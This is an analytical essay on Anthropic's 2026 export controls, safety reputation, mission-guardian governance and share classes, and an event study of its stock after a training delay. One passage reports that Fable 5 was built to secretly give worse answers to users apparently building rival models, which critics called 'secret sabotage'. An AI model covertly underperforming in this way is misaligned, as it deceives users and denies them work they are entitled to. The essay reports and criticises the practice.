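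Access to Fable returned on 1 July, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for and deal with security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises.

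The shutdown could have slowed research as well as sales, because many of Anthropic's foreign-born staff needed the models for their work. It may also have made some customers less willing to rely on a single lab. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to find every system that depended on the two models and consider a substitute. No one has published an estimate of the lost revenue.

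### Was this political backlash?

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "political backlash" over its positions on safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a related warning that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. The backlash had already begun when the company filed the prospectus. The president had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to drop it.

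The export controls are less clearly part of the same backlash. They came only three and a half months after the Pentagon orders, applied to one company, and used a power the Commerce Department had never used before. David Sacks supported the controls, although he opposes licensing AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) reports that he denied any link with the earlier disputes and thought the problem was easy to solve.

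Several facts support him. The warning came from an investor that would lose money if Anthropic did badly. The government lifted the controls within three weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted a model that month, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request. A sudden fear about security therefore seems a better explanation than revenge, although months of hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic's objections.

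Anthropic's own warnings may have contributed. It had restricted Mythos in the spring because of what hackers could do with it, so officials who believed the warnings had reason to be alarmed when someone got past the safeguards on a public version. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. A lab that is frank about its models' dangers can attract restrictions that a less open competitor avoids, at least until that competitor's models are as capable.

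### Hiring and resignations

Safety-focused labs seem to recruit and keep staff more easily. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic in 2024 soon after leaving OpenAI over its treatment of safety.

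Besides its mission, Anthropic probably attracted staff through its rapid growth and the fast-rising value of its employees' shares. DeepMind kept nearly as many of its staff, although it belongs to a large advertising company. A focus on safety also does not guarantee that staff will stay. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and left about six months later for a start-up.

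Some of Anthropic's benefits suit people who care about more than pay. Huamani reports that the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their own. The stock market listing could give employees who stayed mainly for the money less reason to remain, because they will be able to sell their shares. The mission may then matter more to retention.

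People who join a lab for its mission may also leave, and say why, if they think it has abandoned that mission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His message set off a debate across the industry, and Amodei responded with the essay that called for all labs to slow down. The order of events suggests that one resignation can put pressure on a chief executive, though Amodei may have been planning such an essay anyway. Coxon's departure would probably have attracted much less notice at a lab that had never promised to be careful.

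There is no good measure of how many researchers refuse to work at Anthropic because they think it is speeding up a dangerous technology. Retention figures leave them out because they never joined, so the figures probably make a safety reputation look somewhat more helpful for recruitment than it is.

### Being judged by a higher standard

A lab that asks people to trust it because it is careful gives them a standard to hold it to. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with severe AI risks, has organised a statement that Anthropic is not a safe lab. Few people would make that point about a company that had never claimed to be safe. The protesters on the day of the stock market listing, Coxon among them, also gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters rather than those of a less cautious rival. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*,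 reports that critics expect the listing to test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success.

Critics had already been quick to apply such a standard when Anthropic released Fable 5. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the 319-page document published with the model disclosed that Fable was designed to give worse answers, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using it to build a rival's frontier model. Researchers found the passage within hours, and Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the practice "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and began telling users when the restriction applied, but kept the restriction. Critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, which gives labs a reason to be less open.

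The public responds unevenly to labs' safety decisions. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", and lowered it again to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that investors ignored the downgrades. It argues that people reward safety they can see, such as a refusal that ends up in court, but not decisions about whether to train a model. Labs can publicise those decisions too, as Anthropic did in November when it announced that it had delayed a training run, but outsiders find them harder to check than a refusal to sign a contract.

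Amodei raised the standard again on the day of the listing, when he promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. He told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen to go at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled is consistent with this, since a company can speed up and still go slower than it could. But the public has to take that restraint largely on trust, because it sees only the speed.

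### The charge that safety talk is marketing

Some critics think Anthropic talks about catastrophe because doing so helps sell Claude. They argue that warning people AI might end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful, and makes the company look like the right one to buy from. The comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* made a similar point in September 2026, when an actor playing Amodei said of the leading labs, "We do not condone what we are doing." The character's closing line, "I urge you to urge me to stop", later appeared on a sign at the protest. Huamani reports that defenders say the company is simply being open about dangers it believes are real. Its founders were worried about these dangers before they had anything to sell.

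A lab's statements can't show whether its safety stance is sincere, because an insincere lab could make the same ones. Its willingness to lose money is better evidence. A lab that cares only about money will refuse a contract only if it expects to gain more from people who admire the decision than it loses in revenue. A lab that also values the principle will accept a net loss, up to the value it places on that principle. A refusal therefore distinguishes the two only when the lab expects a net loss. For example, if Anthropic expected a refusal to lose it $2 billion, marketing could explain the decision if it also expected to gain $3 billion, but not if it expected to gain only $500 million.

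Two days before Anthropic refused the Pentagon, Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, so it knew much of what it was risking. It could not have known that a judge would block most of this within a month, or how many people would download its app. The refusal looks like a large gamble for a company interested only in publicity, so it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was sincere.

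Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The decision attracted less publicity, so it is harder to explain as an advertisement for safety. However, the figure is his own, and the decision matched what the US government wanted at the time.

Sincere beliefs can still be useful in marketing, and the evidence about the Pentagon doesn't rule out commercial motives for some warnings. But if Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of Mythos to impress customers, it ran a considerable risk, because officials who took the danger seriously had Fable switched off three days after its release.

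## Control by mission guardians and access to capital

A lab can make its safety promises harder to break by giving a person or body, called a mission guardian, the power to enforce them against its investors. Among frontier labs, OpenAI has its nonprofit and Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Investors have reason to dislike guardians, who can give up profits with none of their own money at stake. If investors therefore pay less for shares, the lab can buy fewer chips, and its progress slows even if the guardians never intervene.

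### The governance discount

The governance discount is the amount by which investors value a company less because of who controls it. As a fraction, it is

d = 1 − P/P*,

where P is the price investors pay for a share and P* is what they would pay for the same business if shareholders controlled it in the ordinary way. If d is negative, investors are paying a premium.

A small risk that recurs every year can cause a large discount. Suppose investors think there is a 2% chance each year that the guardians will make a decision that halves the company's value. The expected loss is 1% a year. A standard formula values a company at next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If r − g is 5%, the expected loss raises it to 6%, and the price falls by a sixth.

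Investors can also pay the full price but ask for better terms, such as a right to take their money back, a veto over some decisions, or a promise that the company will change its structure before they hand over the rest of the money. The reported valuation doesn't reflect these terms, so a lab can have a high valuation and still have made concessions to investors because of its governance.

Guardians can reduce profits without drastic action. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who thinks needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Axios expected that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation alone might lead some investors to discount its shares.

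Some investors might instead pay more for shares in a lab with mission guardians. A chief executive whose pay depends on a rising share price may take risks that shareholders would refuse. If a launch has a 95% chance of raising a company's value by 3% and a 5% chance of destroying it, shareholders lose about 2% on average, so a guardian who stops the launch spares them that expected loss. Investors who own shares across the economy also have reason to want caution, because an AI disaster would damage their other holdings. A guardian can also make a lab's promises more believable to customers and staff, which may bring in sales or make hiring easier. Whether investors pay more or less depends on whether they expect the guardians to prevent more losses than they cause.

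### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's mission guardian was its nonprofit board, which controlled the for-profit company and had capped what investors could earn from it. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used the board's power to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

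The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so many employees stood to lose a great deal of money. The following Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, which also offered jobs to OpenAI's other staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow Altman, according to Gioino. The board gave way, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

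The share sale then went ahead, and press reports in early 2024 put the valuation at $80 billion or more. Investors therefore lost little in the end, but they may still have considered the board's power harmful. By the time they paid, three of the four directors who had voted against Altman had left the board, and the staff had shown that they could reverse a board decision by threatening to leave. The guardians were much weaker than before the crisis, so investors had less reason to demand a discount.

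Safety was at most part of the reason the directors dismissed Altman. Their announcement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said he had repeatedly withheld information and had, for example, given inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and concluded that trust had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors testified in a 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. Any board might dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust, but OpenAI was unusual because its investors could not replace the directors afterward.

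### Funding that depended on a restructuring

After the crisis, investors began to make their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 it announced that it would raise up to $40 billion more at a valuation of $300 billion, mostly from the Japanese company SoftBank. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

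The clearest sign of a governance discount at any frontier lab is in the terms of OpenAI's funding round. The valuation was $300 billion either way, but OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of the investment if it kept its old structure.

But investors disliked that structure's cap on their returns and the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI removed only the cap. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director. One of the foundation's committees can also veto decisions on safety grounds. SoftBank still paid the rest of its investment, even though the nonprofit had kept control.

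SoftBank may have cared mainly about the cap, and it may also have thought the new guardians would cause little trouble. Gioino reports Fried's view that Altman selected the current board and that its members are "probably not going to do anything crazy" in the near term. Fried still thinks the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were, and that investors should judge the arrangement by what less friendly successors might do with it.

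### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Fried and his Harvard colleague Idan Reiter set out the case against guardians in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They note that guardians choose one another and investors cannot replace them. They add that a company cannot reward guardians for doing their job well, because benefiting society, unlike making a profit, is an open-ended goal. If both premises are true, guardians face little pressure to avoid mistakes of any kind.

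Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because they will give in to investors, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much, harming investors and achieving the opposite of their mission. They call this "double trouble" and name the danger after the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think it first happened.

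When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. Nine of the board's eleven directors chose their own successors, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel and the West Bank.

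Customers boycotted Unilever in response, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its shares or bonds. New York's fund alone held $111 million of shares. Fried and Reiter report that shareholders lost almost $10 billion in a very short period. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream wherever the directors had wanted to stop sales. Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

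The $10 billion loss is a weak measure of what the guardians cost, because Unilever published disappointing results three days after the announcement. Fried and Reiter mention these results but do not separate the two effects. An article they cite for the fall in the share price has a headline attributing it to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and writes that the shares fell by more than a fifth in half a year. The guardians' share of that loss is even harder to identify, because by then investors were also unhappy about Unilever's failed attempt to buy a large consumer-health business. The pension funds' sales came to almost $1 billion, less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion.

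The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is better supported. They wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but Unilever made sure sales there would continue. In a later settlement, they did get Unilever to agree to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers.

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems at OpenAI. The directors put investors at risk of losing everything, and afterward Altman was still in charge, while most of the original directors and many safety-minded researchers had left. The risk to investors did not materialize, since the valuation recovered within months. The harm to safety is plausible but hard to establish, because some of those researchers might have left anyway, and those who joined Anthropic could continue their safety work there. If the directors' main concern was Altman's honesty,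 they were also doing a normal part of any board's job.

### How much three cases can show

Fried and Reiter count only three companies whose guardians can override investors to protect a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both arrangements broke down. Two failures are weak evidence that such arrangements usually fail, because even if only one in four were bound to fail, both would fail one time in sixteen.

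The record looks milder when measured in years. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI went about four years after setting up its profit-making arm. Two crises in a combined 25 years is a rate of 8% a year. If each crisis permanently took 6% off a company's value, roughly what Unilever lost in July 2021, the expected loss would be about 0.5% a year. With r − g at 5%, as before, this would justify a discount of about 9%. The estimate is very rough. It leaves out the chance of a total loss, which OpenAI's investors narrowly escaped, and it attributes all of Unilever's fall to the guardians.

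A foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, a trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and both companies have outside shareholders. Fried and Reiter leave the companies out because their missions fit well with profit. That is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to cases where a mission often conflicts with profit. If caution helps a lab win customers, its guardians and investors will disagree less often.

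Ben & Jerry's is also a poor model of an AI lab, since its board oversaw one small brand inside a huge company. Unilever could give away the Israeli business and later separate itself from the whole brand. The guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic have power over the whole company, so an investor can't cut off the part they control. This makes them more dangerous to investors than Ben & Jerry's board was to Unilever's shareholders. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

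Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's design more workable because a supermajority of its shareholders could remove the guardians. Fried expects guardians who can be removed to back down when investors strongly object. He and Reiter admit that such a "kill switch" also makes the guardians less able to protect the public. They doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do the public much good in any case, since other companies would take the profitable opportunities those labs gave up.

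### Anthropic's share classes

As originally set up, the trust held a special class of shares that let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In an April 2026 statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board.

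The trust's majority didn't last. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists the directors in early October. The trust could elect four of the seven, but one of its seats was empty. Dario and Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors held the other three. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so the empty seat gave him the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

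Anthropic created new kinds of shares for its stock market listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that it asked existing shareholders to approve a structure that gave the founders control of most votes. The prospectus describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
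| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The ordinary votes elect the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three without anyone's help. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use that vote, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has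 been below three for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Even without the founders, an outsider would then need a long time to take over the board.

The trust has no end date. Its trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, they are less likely to stop a profitable release over a disputed danger, so investors have less to fear from them and people who hoped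 the trust would stop such releases have more reason to worry.

### Who can remove the trust

In 2023 the trust's designers wrote that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes them calling this "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders' interests. The post's title suggests the objection that trustees may never dare to oppose investors who can remove them for it. Outsiders could not judge how serious this problem was because Anthropic had not published the required majority or the rest of the trust agreement.

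The new share classes changed who can use such a power. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters, even if they all vote the same way. In a passage Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic tells public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

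This weakens Fried and Reiter's argument, published before the listing, that investors could accept Anthropic's guardians because investors could dismiss them. Since the listing, the company's founders and staff have been the people best placed to overrule the guardians. They own many shares, so they also lose money if the trust makes an expensive mistake. But they may care more about the mission, or about their own control, than an outside shareholder does, and an outside shareholder who disagrees with them can do little except sell.

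Investors can still ask a court to enforce the trust agreement, but not to end it, and few would qualify. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case. The founders' Class F share doesn't count toward the total. At the value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, 10% would be worth roughly $100 billion.

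The trust's power is also limited. According to Sharma, one of its four board seats is subject to additional approval. Without that director, the trust would have three of seven seats, the same number as the founders can fill. The founders therefore have the stronger position for now. The trust will matter most if a majority of the founders leave, because their special share will then disappear and the trust's will remain.

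### The money Anthropic raised

None of this kept investors away. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November it raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public at $83 each.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) also reports a concurrent $26 billion private sale to seven companies. This brought the total to nearly $120 billion, including the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy. After fees and about $2 billion for shareholders who sold some of their own shares, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. That is well above the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing power, due in the year to September 2027.

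About $104.5 billion of this was new money. The rest, $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD, replaced financing that the two companies had already agreed to provide under certain conditions.

The private buyers also had unusual reasons to invest. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and they received Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they gain from its growth as suppliers as well as shareholders. Suppliers also have some protection through contracts, which cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Their willingness to buy is therefore poor evidence of what an investor with no such contract would pay for shares without ordinary votes. Zinner notes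 that there is no sign that suppliers have used these rights to pressure the company.

### Reconciling the valuations

Anthropic's share price probably rose about 41% between May and the November listing, after adjusting for a stock split. Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives a price of $589.01 in May, and the listing price was $83. At the May price, a valuation of $965 billion implies about 1.64 billion shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company in October, which implies about 17 billion in all. The company must therefore have split each share into several, probably ten. If it was ten, the May price was equivalent to $58.90.

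At $83 a share, 17 billion shares are worth about $1.4 trillion. The market value of $1.75 trillion reported for the end of the first day works out to about $103 a share if there are 17 billion shares, or about $92 if there are 19 billion. Both counts can be reasonable, because some valuations include only existing shares, while others add those that employees are due to receive. The extra shares sold in the listing also raise the total. On the second day the price closed at $88.91, which makes 17 billion shares worth about $1.5 trillion. Part of the gap between the reported valuations may therefore come from how the shares were counted.

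The price per share is a better guide than a company's total value to how investors' opinion changed. When a company sells new shares, its total value rises by the cash it receives, even if investors think no better of the business.

### Labs without guardians

People who had seen OpenAI's crisis from the inside founded both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, who started Thinking Machines in 2025, had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. Gioino reports that neither founder gave their new company a mission guardian.

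| Lab and date | Who can override investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Nonprofit board | $157 billion, with a possible refund |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Nonprofit board | $300 billion, with half the money conditional |
| Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 | No mission guardian | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | No mission guardian | $12 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | $965 billion |
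| Anthropic, November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust and founders | About $1.4 trillion at the offer price |

The labs with guardians are worth far more than Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, but they also had large businesses. Investors in the other two were betting on famous founders who had not yet released a product. The valuations therefore can't show whether a guardian raises or lowers a lab's price.

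The founders' choices may be more informative than the valuations. Sutskever and Murati could have copied the trust but didn't, even though Sutskever had made safety the whole purpose of his company. They may have expected a guardian to put investors off, and may also have preferred to keep control themselves. Murati reportedly has enough votes on her company's board to outvote everyone else, so her investors accepted someone who could override them, though she was a founder, not a guardian.

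### Why large sums don't rule out a discount

A company can raise a record amount and still be worth less than it would be under different control. Suppose investors would have paid $92.20 for an Anthropic share if ordinary shareholders had controlled the company, but paid $83 because they did not, a discount of 10%. Without that discount, Anthropic would have received about $119 billion from the public and private sales instead of $107 billion for the same number of shares. Losing $12 billion would matter to a lab short of chips, but the record listing would not reveal the loss, because nobody can observe the price investors would have paid under different control.

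Rapid growth makes a governance discount even harder to detect. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter of 2026, which could raise its value by far more than any plausible governance discount would lower it. The share price rose 41% between May and November, while the founders were taking control of most of the votes. That rise doesn't show that investors liked the change, because the price might have risen by 50% without it.

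PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated Anthropic's governance as a risk. Before the company published its prospectus, the report scored its governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5. That was the widest range for any item it scored, and nearly all of it was below 8.0. The open questions included whether the founders would take control and whether the trust would keep its status. The score reflected uncertainty about the structure, but it doesn't measure how much investors lowered the price.

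Experience with other founder-controlled companies is hard to interpret. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This might mean that founders with secure control run companies better, or that investors had demanded a discount at the listing and the shares, initially too cheap, later caught up. Successful founders can also insist on extra votes more easily than weak ones, so the votes may not have affected the returns. In 2025, 41% of newly listed American companies had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, so investors may have become used to having little say.

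A better test would compare the same company under two structures over a short period, when little else had changed. OpenAI may provide one. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement, should its structure prevent it from listing its shares at a reasonable valuation. Comparing what investors offered before and after such a change would give the most direct measurement yet of how much they lower the price when a company has a guardian.

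## How markets react to safety news

Before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, outsiders could see how investors valued the company only when it raised money or its private shares changed hands. Now they can see a price throughout every trading day. If investors think a safety decision changes the company's value, the price should move soon after they hear about it. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run, and the shares rose by almost 16% that day. The rise had several possible causes besides investors rewarding caution.

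### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate a share's response to news from its ordinary ups and downs. They start with a period before the news, often 100 trading days or more, and fit a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's. If the market's return on a later day is M, the line predicts a return of a + bM for the share. Here b is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is its usual return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the gap between the actual return, R, and this prediction:

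AR = R − (a + bM).

Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.5, and the share rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1%. The expected return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 2.5%. If the share's abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.2%, this one is about twice that, just large enough for economists to think it wasn't due to chance alone.

Researchers also add up abnormal returns over several days, in case investors need time to understand the news. If the abnormal return is 2.5% on the first day and −0.5% on the next, the two-day total is 2%. But the standard deviation of ordinary movements also grows, roughly with the square root of the number of days. Over two days it is 1.7%, so a total of 2% no longer stands out from ordinary movements.

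An event study can show when investors changed their valuation of a company, and by how many dollars. If several announcements came on the same day, it can't show which one caused the change. It captures only the part of the news that surprised investors, and it leaves out effects on people who don't own the shares. If a delay prevents a disaster that would have harmed only non-shareholders, the share price may not change.

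### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). On 30 November they closed at $106.45, up 15.86% (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 2026). The approximate prices in the table were calculated from that percentage and those in Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

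| Date | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| 23 November | About $87.60 | −1.5% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| 25 November | About $82.79 | +1.1% |
| 27 November | About $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |

Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei's announcement. They were up 11.4% by early afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026), and kept rising until the close. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening, when investors had already been able to respond to the delay.

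The share price rose $14.57 from the previous close. 정 puts the increase in Anthropic's market value at $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion, which implies about 13.3 billion shares. Including shares that employees are due to receive brings the total to about 17 billion shares and the increase to almost $250 billion.

The wider market explains little of this. The S&P 500 rose 0.65% that day and the Nasdaq Composite 1.45%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Nobody can yet estimate Anthropic's b well, but it is probably above 1, since investors widely treat the company as a proxy for AI shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). If a is 0 and the Nasdaq stands for the market, the abnormal return is 14.4% with a b of 1 and 11.5% with a b of 3. The market would account for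 the whole rise only if b were about 11.

The shares kept rising over the next few days. They were at $112.71 on the morning of 2 December (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). The next day they reached a record $123.18 and were at $119.68 in the early afternoon (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). That was 30% above the last close before the announcement. The Nasdaq rose 1.31% on 1 December (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*) and fell 0.45% on 2 December (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*).

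### Why the price says little about the delay

Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, which gives five close-to-close price changes. Economists would normally want at least 100. The standard deviation of those five changes is about 7.7%, several times what is usual for a large, established company.

With so few observations, a test also has to allow for error in the estimates of the average and the standard deviation. Ignoring movements in the wider market, a one-day rise would have had to exceed about 22% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the shares had kept behaving as they did in their first week, they would have moved at least as much as they did on 30 November, up or down, on about one day in nine. The further rise to $119.68 isn't conclusive either, because the standard deviation for four days is about 15%.

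The direct effect of a six-week delay could easily be too small to detect. Suppose the delay pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and changes nothing else. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the company loses about 1.1% of its value, or $13 billion. With daily movements of 7.7%, economists would need almost 400 similar announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The loss would be larger if rivals used the six weeks to take customers.

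The listing price may also have reflected some of this news already. EconoTimes reported on the day of the listing that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pre-training of a new model, to strengthen protection against theft. Whether or not this was the delay that Amodei announced, investors who had read the prospectus knew that the company would delay training for security.

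The price does show that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though they may still have thought it would lose the company some money. If the delay alone had halved Anthropic's value, other news would have had to more than double it on the same day, which is hard to believe. But a 5% loss from the delay would have required a gain of only 22% from everything else.

### What else investors may have been responding to

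정 reports an interpretation that investors rewarded caution because it made the company more trustworthy. They may have expected safer models to win more customers or thought a serious accident had become less likely. The rise seems too large for this to be the whole explanation. If a lower risk of losing everything caused the rise, investors must have put that risk at about 14% or more before the announcement and believed that Amodei's plans removed nearly all of it.

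They may instead have hoped for rules that would favour the leading labs. Ortutay reports that in the same essay Amodei proposed mandatory tests, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block training, all of which could hold back Anthropic's competitors. But investors seemed to regard new rules as a danger to the industry. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) lists the prospect of tougher restrictions, after Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, among the worries that had driven AI shares down that month. If investors had suddenly expected an industry-wide slowdown, they should also have sold shares in its suppliers, but the memory maker Micron rose 6.7% that day and the chipmaker Broadcom rose 3.8%.

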